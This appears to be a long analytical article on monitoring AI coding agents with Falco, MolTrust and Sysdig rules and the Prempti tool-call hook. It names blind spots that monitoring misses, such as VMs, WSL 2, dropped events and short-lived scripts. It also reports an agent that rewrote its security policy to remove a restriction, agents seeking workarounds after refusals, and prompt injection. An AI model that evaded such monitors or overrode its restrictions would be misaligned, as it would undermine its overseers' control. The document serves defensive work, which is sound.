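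Timing is probably the bigger problem in ordinary use. In the main test, each scan ran within seconds of the agent starting, when the DNS cache still held the provider's name. In a separate test, agents kept one connection open to each of four providers that use content-delivery networks. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer identify any of the connections, although all were still open. It could identify the OpenAI connection for about a minute at most. An agent that holds one connection for an hour therefore has at most about a one in twelve chance of being identifiable when the hourly scan runs, unless some program looks up the provider's name again.

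Intermittent agents are hard to catch even when their provider has a reserved address range. In one test, 40 scans at random moments while such an agent was working found it 15 times. Scanning also missed a five-second script that had finished before the scan, and an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux environment that Windows offers developers. WSL 2 runs in a virtual machine whose processes don't appear in Windows's own tables.

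Continuous monitoring would help with the short-lived agents. Canale and Soulis suggest but don't test a rule that reports any process that looks up a model service's name and then starts a shell. On Linux, a kernel monitor could observe the system calls that open the connection and start the shell, whenever they happen. It would still need a way to recognise the service, because the system call that opens a connection carries only a numeric address. Sysdig, the company that created Falco, has written a Falco rule that applies earlier, when someone installs an agent.

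### When an approved agent creates something unapproved

Agents can also leave scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers behind, and some of these may call models and create more. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show why this might matter. Let X be the number of unapproved items in a company, and A the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each month,

next month's X = (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA.

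Here δ is the share of items the company retires or people abandon, φ is the share that can themselves create new items, σ is how many each of those creates, and ρ is how many each employee's agent use adds. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. With the paper's illustrative values, σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, so the existing stock grows by 5 per cent a month even without additions from employees. Raising δ to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten items per employee. Nobody has measured σ, and the paper doesn't claim that any company has crossed the threshold. The model mainly explains the paper's emphasis on detection, since a company can't deliberately retire something it hasn't found.

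A registered agent can also add to the number of unregistered agents. *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines how this could happen when a person has approved every change to the agent. Campbell uses "composition" for the tools, data sources, permissions, policies, infrastructure and child agents that an agent works with. Composition drift occurs when that set departs from the terms of its approval.

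Sometimes the drift is easy to define, as when an agent runs with a tool that isn't on its approved list. Campbell is more interested in cases where the two lists match. Let P be what the policy allows, B the agent's approved components, and reach(B) everything those components could do in combination. The problem arises when

grant(cᵢ) ⊆ P for every approved change cᵢ, but reach(B) ⊄ P.

Permissions that are each within policy can combine into something the policy forbids. In Campbell's example, an agent has permission to summarise one dataset. It then receives three more permissions: to create temporary stores for that dataset, to read a second, sensitive dataset, and to delegate work to a child agent that inherits its access. The agent copies the sensitive data into a store, keeps it past its time limit as a searchable index, and gives the child a standing credential to query it. Nobody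 approved the index, and it appears in no inventory. Campbell also describes an agent that gains a second summarising tool, a looser rate limit and a formatting tool. Those three changes are also approved, but their combination stays within policy.

The two scenarios show that Campbell's definition can separate a dangerous sequence of approvals from a harmless one. He says he has run no experiment and makes no claim about how well a detector would work. He specifies a simulation but leaves running it for later, along with the difficult job of calculating reach(B) for a real permission system. His proof that the check raises no false alarms assumes that the policy is correct, the observations are accurate and the calculation never overstates what the agent can reach. Whether agents often drift like this is an open question.

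The example also proves less than Campbell intends. The first new permission covered only the original dataset and had a time limit, so the agent broke both conditions when it built the index. A storage service that enforced them would have prevented the lasting copy without calculating any combined reach. Campbell allows for this by calling a failure "potential" when existing controls would block it. A clearer example would be an agent with one permission to read customer records and another to email outsiders. Security teams have long looked for such combinations, and AgentCap refuses them within a session. Campbell adds a repeat of this check whenever someone approves a change, even if the approvals are months apart.

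Agent Detector wouldn't help much here, because it would treat the parent agent as approved, and the index might not be on the laptop. Campbell would instead compare the company's cloud resources with its inventory and assign anything unexplained to the sponsor of the agent that created it. This works only if there is a record of which agent created the resource and somebody registered that agent.

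## How Falco works, shown on a test with a signed agent permission

Falco receives a record of each relevant system call soon after a program makes it, so it is more likely than an hourly scan to catch a short-lived script. Someone still has to write the company's decisions about agents into Falco's rules.

MolTrust, a small project in Zurich that issues identities and signed permissions to AI agents, tried this in spring 2026. It set up a test agent whose permission forbade configuration changes. The agent tried to create a file under /etc, and Falco raised two alerts. MolTrust announced the result as enforcement in the kernel, although by its own account container permissions blocked the write and Falco only reported the attempt.

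### From a system call to an alert

Falco's documentation describes it as a "kernel monitoring and detection agent". Suppose the company from the earlier example has moved its coding agent from the developer's laptop to a container named coding-agent. The agent is still trying to raise the limit on open files, so it runs a shell command to create the file /etc/security/limits.d/90-agent.conf.

The shell opens the file by making a system call named openat to the kernel. The call includes the path and some flags, which here mean "create this file and open it for writing". The kernel checks the permissions and returns a number. If it allows the call, the number is a file descriptor, a small integer such as 3 that the program uses to refer to the open file. If it refuses, the number is negative and stands for an error, such as EACCES for "permission denied".

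Falco's driver runs inside the kernel, either as a kernel module or as an eBPF program. It copies out the type of call, the time, the calling thread, the path, the flags and the result. The record includes the result, so it can't be complete until the call has ended. By then the kernel has already allowed or refused the call, so the driver can only record the outcome.

The driver puts the record in a buffer, an area of memory it shares with the main Falco program, which runs outside the kernel. Falco reads the records in order. The shell doesn't wait for Falco, and may have started its next command before Falco reads the record of the last one. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF monitor for AI agents, also delivers its records asynchronously.

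The driver and the main program must use the same record format. Each driver passes records in its own way, and this can change between releases, according to Falco's documentation for version 0.43. Falco therefore checks at startup that the driver and the main program are compatible. Compatibility is less of a problem with the newer eBPF driver because it is included in the Falco program, according to the documentation for an earlier version.

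A raw record lacks much of the information a rule needs. If the shell then writes text to the file, that system call contains descriptor 3 and the text, but no path. Falco therefore keeps tables of the running processes, their parents and their open files, and updates the tables as records arrive. From these it can work out that descriptor 3 is the file under /etc, that the process is a shell, and that the harness started the shell. It also gets the container's name from the software that runs the containers.

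Falco then compares the completed event with its rules. Each rule is a condition that is true or false of a single event. A rule can check the process's parents, because they are in the tables, but it can't easily express a sequence of events, such as the finance agent reading a protected report and then contacting the support desk.

When a condition is true, Falco sends an alert. It can write the alert to a file or the system log, pass it to another program or send it to a web address, according to older Falco documentation. Stopping the process requires a separate responder. Falco Talon, a companion project, can delete a container's pod or cut off its network when a chosen rule raises an alert. Without a responder, a company has a record of what happened, and any response is left to its staff.

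### A rule for writes under /etc

The following rule would report the coding agent's attempt:

```yaml
- rule: Agent opened a file under /etc for writing
  desc: Report attempts to change configuration
  condition: >
    evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
    and evt.is_open_write = true
    and fd.name startswith /etc/
    and container.name = "coding-agent"
  exceptions:
    - name: library_index
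      fields: [proc.name, fd.name]
      comps: [=, startswith]
      values:
        - [ldconfig, /etc/ld.so.cache]
  output: >
    Agent opened a file under /etc for writing
    (file=%fd.name result=%evt.res process=%proc.name
    parent=%proc.pname container=%container.name)
  priority: CRITICAL
```

The condition is true only when the event is one of three system calls that open files, the program asked to write, the path starts with /etc/, and the call comes from the named container. The rule looks for files opened for writing instead of write calls because programs make so many write calls that Falco skips them by default. A program also usually has to open a file before it can write to it.

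The exception covers ldconfig, a program that rebuilds an index of shared libraries after someone installs a package. Falco treats the exception as if the condition ended with "and not (the process is ldconfig and the path starts with /etc/ld.so.cache)". Without it, every such installation would raise a critical alert. Falco raises no alert for events that match an exception, so it makes sense to name both the program and the file.

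The output is the text of the alert. Falco replaces each name after a percent sign with a value from the event. The alert would contain "result=EACCES" if the kernel refused the agent's request, or "result=SUCCESS" if the kernel allowed it. The priority is a label that helps people sort alerts, and it doesn't change what happens to the process.

As written, the rule reports both successful and failed attempts. Adding "and fd.num >= 0" would limit it to successes, because a failed call doesn't produce a valid file descriptor. Falco's stock rules include this test in their shared definition of opening a file for writing, and have another definition for failed attempts. A rule built on the first definition won't report an agent that repeatedly tries to change /etc and is refused each time.

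A company also can't assume that Falco comes with the rule it needs. Falco's older documentation lists reads and writes under /etc among the behaviour that the default rules check. By July 2025 the project had 90 rules but shipped only 25 with the software, and the others had to be installed separately (Falco, 2025). Any rule also needs to be tested with the action it is meant to catch. iximiuz Labs' practical tutorial *Falco* requires learners to prove that their rule raises an alert, and notes that the command everyone tries first doesn't trigger it.

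Falco can also apply this kind of rule to an agent's tool calls, as shown in an example from Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*. Unlike system-call monitoring, this method can't detect what a program does after it starts. If an agent compiles and runs a program, the tool calls include those two commands but not the program's own actions, as CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges.

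### The permission and the test

*From Specification to Deployment* (Kroehl, 2026), a MolTrust preprint, describes MolTrust's signed permission, the Agent Authorization Envelope, which has three parts. The mandate lists allowed and denied actions, the constraints set conditions such as spending limits and permitted hours, and the validity section names the issuer, the agent and the expiry date. A denial overrides an allowance, and anything the envelope doesn't allow is forbidden. The issuer signs the whole document, so anyone with the issuer's public key can detect any changes.

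MolTrust's servers could already reject a request from an agent that lacked permission. MolTrust hoped Falco would cover changes to local files, which never reach those servers.

In MolTrust's *We Enforced AI Agent Authorization at the Linux Kernel Level* (2026), the company reports that its infrastructure engineer, Harald Rössler, installed Falco with three custom rules on a production gateway for OpenClaw. The test agent's envelope denied two actions, named policy.modify and config.write. The agent then tried to create a file with touch, a standard command that makes an empty file if none exists. Falco raised these alerts:

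| Priority | Message | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Unexpected process spawned | Process: touch |
| Critical | Agent wrote to restricted path | File: /etc/falco-proof-test; user: node |

Falco doesn't read or verify the envelope, so someone has to translate "config.write" into system calls and paths. In a draft technical specification, MolTrust (2026) says that it derives the rules from the denied actions. In its example, the envelope denies /etc/*, and the rule monitors open, openat and write calls on paths under /etc.

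A path pattern is fairly easy to translate into a Falco rule, but "policy.modify" is harder because a policy could be a local file, a row in a database or a setting in a cloud service. The signature protects the wording of the permission but not the translation. If somebody translates it badly, or changes the envelope without updating the rule, the signature will still be valid while Falco applies the wrong restriction.

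In the first alert, MolTrust labelled the start of the program `touch` a violation of the envelope, but starting a program isn't one of the two denied actions. It might still be a violation if the envelope forbids whatever it doesn't allow, but MolTrust doesn't give the list of allowed actions. A rule that reports every unexpected program could also be very noisy for a coding agent, which starts new programs all day.

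### From the container to the agent

The alerts identify a container, so MolTrust has to match that container to an agent. It does this through Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and lets whoever deploys a pod attach annotations, which are named pieces of text. MolTrust uses one annotation for the agent's identifier and another for the identifier of the agent's envelope.

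Falco connects the system call to a process and the process to a container. The container belongs to a pod, whose annotation contains the agent's identifier. A small program that MolTrust calls a bridge turns the alert into a record for the agent's history. MolTrust ties each agent to a principal (the person, organisation or other agent it acts for), so the record can eventually lead to somebody responsible.

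This method works without the agent's cooperation. Falco can report an attempt even if the agent's own logs omit it, and a process in an ordinary container can't change the pod's annotations without the right Kubernetes permissions. For a pod that contains one agent and nothing else, this is a sensible way to match a process ID to the agent's name.

Everything in the pod gets the same name, so the annotation doesn't distinguish between two agents that share a gateway. An engineer who opens a shell in the container to fix a problem would also appear as the agent. The record that MolTrust specifies contains the rule, system call, path and container, but has no field for the agent's session or the instruction it was following. An investigator would need the harness's logs for those.

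The annotation also would not help much with an unsanctioned agent, because nobody would have attached an identifier to it. A general Falco rule could report what such an agent does, but the bridge would have no agent identity to put in the record.

### Whether the file was ever written

The critical alert reads that the agent "wrote to restricted path", but MolTrust explains below it that container permissions blocked the write. They can't both be literally true, and the discrepancy depends on the rule's condition.

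The explanation is correct if the rule reports failed attempts, though the alert is then misleadingly worded. If the rule reports only successful opens, as one built on Falco's stock definition would, an alert means the kernel opened the file and the explanation is wrong.

The details make the first reading more likely. The alert lists the user as node, which in standard Node.js container images is an account without administrator rights and normally can't create files in /etc. The command, touch, creates an empty file and writes no text to it, so of the three system calls in MolTrust's specification, the alert must have come from one that opens files.

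That isn't conclusive, because a container can have unusual permissions. MolTrust doesn't give the rule's condition in the post or the specification. The rules are part of the bridge's public repository, and anyone who plans to use them should check there for a test of the result, such as the one on the descriptor number.

The wording matters to the person who receives the alert. If an agent has changed a file under /etc, somebody has to find the change, undo it and check what else depended on it, but if the kernel refused the change, there is nothing to undo. Including the result in the output, as the example rule does, would show which happened. The record that MolTrust stores doesn't have a field for the result either. Its example marks the event "VIOLATION" with a confidence of 1.0, and would look the same whether or not the file existed afterwards.

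### Detection under the name of enforcement

The kernel blocked the agent's write by applying the container's file permissions and returning an error, and Falco's driver recorded what had happened. MolTrust writes that it caught the agent "before it could do anything", but the write would have failed in the same way without Falco. If the agent had been running as an administrator with write access to /etc, the file would exist and the same two alerts could have appeared.

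Kroehl's preprint is more careful in places. In describing the kernel layer, Kroehl writes that Falco detects the attempt and submits proof of a violation. The same layer "enforces" file and network boundaries in the diagram, but is described as observing in a note below it. In a white paper, MolTrust goes further and calls itself the first agent trust framework with "kernel-level constraint enforcement". Linux security modules have blocked operations in the kernel for more than twenty years. MolTrust's contribution is to connect kernel alerts to a signed agent permission, which is useful but doesn't block any operations.

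In the draft specification, MolTrust describes the kernel layer as "in progress" in one passage and as live since April 2026 in another. A separate check for dangerous sequences of actions can return the verdict "BLOCK", but in the current phase MolTrust records the action without stopping it.

A recorded violation can still lower the agent's trust score later. This is a number between 0 and 100 that other parties may check before they deal with the agent. But *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) makes clear that the other party decides whether to act on MolTrust's verdict. MolTrust can also revoke credentials, and its specification requires a registry to pass on revocations within 60 seconds, but the agent doesn't need a credential to try to access another local file.

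The alert still has a use, because file permissions stop the write without notifying anyone, and a company may well want to know that an agent is trying to change configuration. But the company should keep the file permissions in place after installing Falco.

### One staged attempt

The test contained one forbidden action, and Falco reported it. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 2.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That figure is a little too pessimistic, because a fixed rule will usually treat the same command the same way each time. For the same reason, repeating touch a hundred times would add very little. The test would have been more informative with a hundred different configuration changes, including some made through scripts, package managers and remote services.

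The test also included no harmless activity, so it gives no false-positive rate. That rate is particularly important for the "unexpected process" rule. If an agent started 2,000 programs a day and the rule wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the agent's history would gain 20 false violations a day. MolTrust anchors these records on a public blockchain, which makes them permanent. Its specification mentions a way to reverse violation records, but somebody would have to review them first. Kroehl acknowledges that "empirical validation at adversarial scale is pending", and measured tests of Falco's accuracy on agents have to come from elsewhere.

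MolTrust says of the blocked write that "an attempt is evidence of intent," and it wants its trust scores to reflect that intent. But an agent could make the same system call to write under /etc because a user asked it to, because an installation script does so routinely, because hidden instructions misled it, or because the model misunderstood the task.

The test file was named falco-proof-test, which suggests that somebody planned the attempt to demonstrate the alert. MolTrust doesn't say whether a model chose the command or an engineer supplied it. Either way, the agent's record now contains a violation its operators wanted. In the specification, the test identity starts with a score of 70 and shows how the score falls after Falco alerts.

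Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, makes nearly the opposite argument for monitoring. He told VentureBeat (2026) that observing actions is a "structured, solvable problem" and that "intent is not". In his view, a monitor is valuable because it records what the agent did, not why. That seems a better description of what Falco can offer.

MolTrust also claims to have solved a problem it calls Gap 1, in which an agent changes the policy that governs its own behaviour. The name comes from VentureBeat's coverage of RSAC, a security conference where CrowdStrike's chief executive described an agent that lacked permission for a repair and removed the restriction by rewriting its company's security policy. The test was much simpler. It created an empty file in /etc, which changed no policy and had no connection to the agent's permission. If a company keeps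 its policies in a cloud service, an agent could change them over an encrypted connection, and a rule for files under /etc would not detect the change.

### The date of the post

MolTrust's post is dated 9 March 2026, but it cites findings from RSAC 2026 as if the conference were over. *RSAC 2026 Starts Today* (2026), a personal blog post, says the conference opened on 22 March. VentureBeat published its list of three gaps during the week of the conference.

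MolTrust's other publications also contradict the date. In *Two of Three*, first published on MolTrust's site in the same week, Lars (2026) announced that the project had closed the other two gaps, but wrote that Gap 1 would need an endpoint sensor (software that monitors the machine itself), which "we don't have". MolTrust also asked on GitHub for partners to help stage a test in which an agent would deliberately try to change its own policy. The proposed test had the same two denied actions as the later experiment.

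Kroehl reported by 22 April that the Falco bridge was live, so the test most likely took place between the last week of March and 22 April. The post may have the wrong date, or MolTrust may have replaced the text of an older page. The error matters for MolTrust's claim to be first, because a reader who trusted the post's date would think that MolTrust had solved the problem two weeks before the conference publicised it. It doesn't affect whether Falco raised the alerts.

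### Events that never reach a rule

An agent can't hide an action from Falco simply by leaving it out of its own logs. MolTrust makes the stronger claim that the agent can't run any code to bypass the kernel layer. But Falco can miss activity on a machine for several reasons, most of which don't involve any effort by the agent.

One is load. The buffer between the driver and the main program has a fixed size. If events arrive faster than Falco can process them, the buffer fills up and the driver discards new events. The programs carry on as usual, because the kernel doesn't hold up their system calls for Falco. The time until the buffer is full is

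time = buffer size ÷ ((events arriving per second − events processed per second) × event size).

Suppose the buffer holds 8 megabytes and an average event is 200 bytes. If programs produce 300,000 events a second and Falco can process 200,000, the backlog grows by 100,000 events a second and fills the buffer in 8,000,000 ÷ (100,000 × 200) = 0.4 seconds. After that, Falco loses one in three events, and the agent's attempt on /etc could easily be among them. Doubling the buffer would delay the first losses to 0.8 seconds, but it wouldn't help with a load that lasts a minute.

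These figures are illustrative, but coding agents routinely run builds and tests, which produce bursts of system calls. Falco counts the events it loses and can raise an alert about the losses, but it can't recover what was in them. Administrators can reduce the losses by enlarging the buffer or by having Falco skip the kinds of system call that no rule needs.

A lost event can also leave Falco with missing or wrong information about later ones. If Falco misses the call that opened a file, it may be unable to identify that file when the program writes to it through descriptor 3. If it misses the start of a process, it may have the wrong name or parent for it. A rule that applies only to descendants of the harness could then fail to match, even though Falco received the event the rule was written to detect.

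Falco also only covers machines where its driver is running, and the newer eBPF driver needs Linux 5.8 or later, according to iximiuz Labs. In Kubernetes, administrators usually install one copy of Falco on every machine in the cluster, and each copy monitors its own machine's kernel. A machine without a copy produces no alerts, so it can look the same as a machine where nothing has gone wrong. Besides reading the alerts, a company therefore has to check that Falco is running everywhere it should be.

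A virtual machine has its own kernel. If an agent runs inside one and Falco runs only on the host, the guest's kernel handles the agent's request to create a file under the guest's /etc. The host might handle some disk activity as a result, but not a request that names the file. Agent Detector had a similar problem with WSL 2. A virtual machine isolates an agent better than a container does, but the company then has to install a monitor inside the virtual machine as well.

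*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer, 2026) examines environments that are hard to monitor for other reasons. SGX enclaves are areas of memory that Intel processors protect from the operating system, and library operating systems build some of the kernel's usual functions into the program. Standard Linux tools often can't place probes in code that runs in these environments, and eBPF programs can't read an enclave's memory.

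Kariuki and colleagues didn't test Falco, and their work is mostly about observing what happens inside a program. An enclave still needs the ordinary part of its program to make system calls, so Falco could record a file the enclave opened through the host. But a system call might no longer correspond closely to what the protected code was trying to do. Few companies are likely to run a coding agent in an enclave at the moment.

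A program designed to avoid notice may also act in ways that a company's rules don't cover.

Responding to an alert takes time because Falco has to read the event, match it and send the alert before the responder can act. If this takes half a second and the agent has started a script that changes 1,000 files a second, the script will change another 500 files before the responder acts. If the responder deletes the pod, Kubernetes by default gives the programs in it up to 30 seconds to shut down, although the responder can request an immediate stop.

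Holding the action until a verifier has checked it avoids that delay. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a prototype that holds an agent pod's outgoing connection in the kernel until a separate verifier decides whether to allow it. For a file operation, the company would need a rule at an LSM hook.

All of these tools rely on a sound kernel. The threat model in *Agent-Warden* assumes that the Linux kernel, the eBPF verifier and runtime, and the privileged program that loads the monitor are trustworthy. Using Falco's eBPF driver requires the same assumption. Loading the driver takes extensive privileges, so the company must protect the Falco installation itself. It must also protect the rules, because Falco can run normally with a rule missing.

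## Falco rules written for coding agents

The example rule for /etc works because the coding agent has a container to itself. On a developer's laptop or a shared build server, the agent's processes run alongside others, so Falco first has to identify which processes belong to the agent.

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes how Sysdig's threat researchers ran each of three command-line agents on a monitored machine and recorded its system calls with Falco and Sysdig's own software. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

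### Three agents, three kinds of process

When a program starts, the kernel records the path of its executable file. The path is enough to recognise Codex CLI, because it is a self-contained Rust program with its own executable.

Gemini CLI is a script that runs on Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript. Its main process has the path of the shared Node.js interpreter, and so would a web server or build tool written in JavaScript. A rule that matched only that path would flag those programs too, so the rule needs to match something more specific, such as the script's name in the launch command.

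Claude Code comes bundled with Bun, another program for running JavaScript, and its main process appears as a Bun executable. The executable's location depends on the installation, so a rule needs a list of possible locations, which someone has to update if Anthropic changes its installer.

Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that a single test for all three agents is impractical. Even after Falco has recognised an agent's main process, it must also identify the shells and compilers that the agent starts, which look the same as anyone else's. The rules do this by following the process tree and treating the harness's descendants as part of the agent. A fourth agent would need its own mapping, and the home-made scripts that Agent Detector looks for have no standard location to map.

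### One reply, 64 program starts

All three agents run the same loop. The harness keeps a connection open to the model and starts a short-lived shell for each command the model requests.

In one recorded session, an agent went through five rounds of this loop in 10 seconds. The developer saw a single reply, but the recording contained 64 execve calls, several encrypted outbound connections and a process tree several levels deep.

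That is about 13 program starts per round, far more than one shell and one command. Hernández and Lo Prete don't break the number down or name the agent and its task, but one command can easily start several programs. Compiling a small C program with gcc, for example, usually involves six: the shell, gcc itself, a compiler, an assembler and two programs for linking.

The session gives some idea of how precise a rule has to be. The earlier calculation for MolTrust's "unexpected process" rule assumed 2,000 program starts a day. An agent working at this session's pace would reach that number in just over five minutes, and a rule that wrongly flagged one start in a thousand would raise a false alarm roughly every two and a half minutes. Few agents would keep up this pace for long, because they spend much of their time waiting for the model or the user, and a ten-second recording can't show the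 average rate.

Security software often learns how a program normally behaves and reports deviations. A web server that suddenly starts a compiler probably deserves attention, but a coding agent might do the same because its user asked it to. Hernández and Lo Prete say agents are closer to human users in this respect than to conventional programs. They consider profiles of normal agent behaviour promising but difficult, and for now their rules flag specific actions that should rarely happen.

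### The four behaviours Sysdig's rules report

The installation rule raises an alert when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches the installation of a known agent. A company that doesn't expect coding agents on its servers can treat the alert as a sign of an unapproved deployment, and other companies can use it to keep an inventory of agents. If the colleague from the earlier example downloaded one of these three agents onto a monitored machine, the company could find out immediately. The rule wouldn't report an agent that was installed before Falco was, or a script that needs no installation.

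Another rule reports any process outside the agent's process tree that reads or writes files in the agent's configuration folder. Each agent keeps its access tokens, session data and settings in a predictable folder in the user's home directory, such as ~/.claude for Claude Code, and any program running under the same account can open it. A thief could use a stolen token to reach the owner's model account and conversation history. The rule needs exceptions for backup programs, which also read the folder, and for text editors, since a developer may open the settings in one.

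The rule for sensitive files reports when one of the agent's own processes reads something like a stored credential. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote it mainly to address prompt injection. Falco can't detect the hidden instructions that mislead the model, but the misled agent still has to make a system call to open the file. One rule can therefore cover many forms of manipulation, as long as they end in the same kind of read.

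It also covers reads that the user wanted. If the coding agent sends its parser fix to GitHub over SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections, git starts the ssh program, which may read the developer's private key. Both programs descend from the harness. A usable rule has to let ssh read the key without letting every other program the agent starts read it.

The remaining rule detects launch options that switch off an agent's safeguards, such as its permission prompts or sandbox. Vendors provide these options for automated jobs in trusted environments, but an altered shell shortcut or build configuration could add one without the developer noticing. The rule searches the launch command for known options, so Falco raises the alert before the agent has done anything, but it doesn't stop the launch. Elastic publishes a rule for the same behaviour, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*.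 On a build server that always starts its agent this way, either rule would raise an alert for every job until someone added an exception.

Hernández and Lo Prete call the four behaviours "high-confidence indicators" and say the team tuned the rules on production workloads. They don't publish a false-positive rate or say how many attacks the rules caught and missed. Sysdig also has a commercial interest in the rules. It announced the detections as a commercial offering at RSAC (Sysdig, 2026) and supplies the rules to Sysdig Secure customers, so outsiders can't easily test them.

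Rules like these usually need continual correction. Sysdig's *Falco Changelog 2025* (2025) lists changes to reduce false positives in at least six rules between 19 and 23 December. These changes predate the coding-agent rules, and frequent corrections are partly a sign of good maintenance. But customers were already using those six rules when Sysdig found that they raised too many false alarms.

### From a process to a session and an account

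If two developers run Claude Code on a shared build server, an investigator needs to know which session triggered an alert. MolTrust's record couldn't have shown this because it identified nothing more specific than the container.

Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields that link an event to a coding agent's session. When a recognised agent starts, Sysdig marks its process as the root of a session. Events from the root's descendants then carry the agent's name, the root's process ID and the session's working directory. Other fields contain the session's identifier, the account signed in to the agent and the organisation associated with the session.

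These last two fields could help detect a colleague using an approved product through a personal account, which Agent Detector misses. A rule could report every session that isn't associated with the company. It would only work for agents that Sysdig recognises, and an account name doesn't prove who was using the account.

The process tree comes from the kernel, but some other information comes from the agent. For system-call events, Sysdig gets the session identifier from the launch command, a record the agent keeps for each process, or the name of the session's transcript file. It reads the session's title and model from the transcript. This is a practical way to find the right session, but files the agent writes are weaker evidence than the kernel's record.

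The library also has fields for changes to an agent's settings, including newly allowed permissions in Claude Code and newly trusted projects in Codex. A company could use these to flag an agent that widens its own permissions. Such a change is much closer to MolTrust's Gap 1 than creating an empty file in /etc, though the fields cover only local settings, not a policy stored in a cloud service. For Codex, another field gives the session's sandbox mode, based on both the launch command and the configuration files. It could reveal a sandbox switched off in a settings file, which a search of the launch command would miss.

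### Checking a tool call before it runs

All these system-call rules detect what an agent has already done or tried to do. According to CNCF, the Falco team introduced an experimental project called Prempti on 12 May 2026. It uses Falco's rule engine to check tool calls before they run.

Prempti relies on a hook in Claude Code, a point where the harness runs another program before it carries out a tool call. (These hooks are unrelated to the hooks in the kernel.) Suppose the coding agent asks to create its file under /etc. Prempti's hook passes the request to an interceptor, a small program that sends Falco the tool's name, the file's path and the agent's working directory. Falco compares these details with its rules. Prempti's default rules deny reads and writes under /etc, so the interceptor returns a denial and Claude Code doesn't create the file.

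Falco's verdict can also be "allow", which lets the call proceed, or "ask", which requires the user to approve or reject it. For example, the default rules return "ask" when the agent tries to access a file outside the project's folder. This safeguard only works if the user is present and still reads the prompts after seeing many of them.

When Falco denies a call, the agent receives an explanation. In an example from Sysdig, an agent tried to save a file in the developer's .ssh folder and received a message that gave the path and labeled it sensitive. The agent can then tell the user or look for an acceptable alternative, though Errico warns that agents may respond to a refusal by looking for an unacceptable one.

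Prempti can block the kind of attempt that MolTrust could only report, because Claude Code waits for the hook's answer before running the tool.

Prempti runs under the developer's own account and, according to the Falco team, doesn't use Falco's kernel driver, so it works on macOS and Windows as well as Linux, and developers can install it without administrator rights. But it has no more privilege than the agent it restrains, the same weakness that Hernández and Lo Prete criticise in agents' built-in safeguards. The Falco team recommends using Prempti alongside a sandbox.

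### A rule against piping to a shell

In a shell command, a vertical bar, or pipe, sends the output of one program to another. A command such as `curl ADDRESS | sh` downloads a script and runs it before anyone can read it. Many legitimate installers use such commands, but hidden instructions can also make an agent run an attacker's code this way.

The Falco team published a Prempti rule that blocks such commands. Its main parts, shortened here, are:

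```yaml
source: coding_agent
condition: >
  tool.name = "Bash"
  and (tool.input_command contains "| sh"
       or ...the same test for bash and zsh)
tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

The source makes Falco apply the rule to tool calls. The condition matches when the agent uses Bash, Claude Code's tool for shell commands, and the command contains a pipe followed by the name of one of three shells. The tag turns a match into a denial. Without such a tag, a Falco rule has a priority and a message but no verdict.

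`curl ADDRESS | sh` meets both requirements, so Falco returns a denial, Claude Code doesn't start the command, and the agent receives a message that includes the blocked text. A command that only downloads the file lacks the pipe and the shell's name, so this rule doesn't block it.

The rule matches the command's text without analyzing what the command would do. As published, it would block `cat release.zip | sha256sum`, which harmlessly calculates a checksum to verify a download, because the command contains "| sh". It would also block a search through the project's documentation for the text "| bash".

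A longer version that CNCF published eight days after the launch checks for seven strings instead of three. The additions include commands with no space after the pipe, but this version would still block the checksum. Matching the shell's name only as a whole word would fix that mistake. The rules that come with Prempti have been adjusted since the launch and may differ from these examples.

### Monitoring mode and guardrails mode

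Prempti has two modes, which use the same rules. Monitoring mode checks each tool call and logs the verdict but allows every call. Guardrails mode, the default, enforces the verdicts. The Falco team recommends running a few sessions in monitoring mode first.

A company could use those sessions to measure its own false-positive rate. Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls in a week, and the log records 20 that the rules would have denied. A reviewer checks all 500 and finds two harmful calls, both among the 20. The rules would have wrongly blocked 18 of the 498 harmless calls, or 3.6 per cent. If ten of those 18 were the checksum command, fixing the rule that blocks it would remove more than half of the mistakes.

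The log can't show exactly what would happen in guardrails mode, because a blocked agent chooses a different next step. Two harmful calls are also too few to show how reliably the rules would catch others. But the exercise takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the developers' work.

Falco calls Prempti an "experimental preview." The newest version in Falco's release notes, 0.2.1, tuned the rules and fixed problems on macOS and Windows. Falco lists Claude Code as the only supported agent, with Codex next, so a company whose developers use several agents would have this check on only one of them. An unsanctioned agent would escape the check unless whoever ran it had also installed Prempti.

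### Running a compiled program

Prempti checks what the agent asks to do, and Falco's kernel driver records what programs do. CNCF illustrates the difference with an agent that writes a C program, compiles it with `gcc main.c -o main` and runs it with `./main`. If the program tries to create a file under /etc and then connects to an outside server, the driver records both actions.

| Step | Event that Prempti checks | Events that Falco's kernel driver records |
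|---|---|---|
| Write the program | A request to write main.c | The opening of main.c |
| Compile it | The command `gcc main.c -o main` | The start of gcc and its helper programs, and the files they open |
| Run it | The command `./main` | The start of the program, its attempt to create the file under /etc, and its connection to the server |

Prempti could block any of the three tool calls, but the two commands look like routine development work, and neither contains the path under /etc or the server's address. Falco's rule for /etc would raise an alert when the program tried to create the file.

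Prempti covers file access best when the agent uses a dedicated tool to read or edit a file, because the path then has its own field. For a shell command, a rule has to find the path in the command text, and many commands don't mention the files they change.

Companies can't simply copy rules between tool-call and system-call monitoring. Prempti's ban on reading files under /etc is strict but workable for tool calls. Applied to system calls, it would flag almost every program the agent started, because most Linux programs open a shared library index in /etc when they start.

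An investigator with both kinds of event could connect the command `./main` to the attempt to create a file under /etc. The session identifier, which Sysdig calls the "join key", shows that both events belong to the same session, but only the hook's events identify the individual tool call. If the agent ran two commands at once, the investigator would need the process tree and the timestamps to work out which one tried to create the file.

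### Sysdig AI Defense

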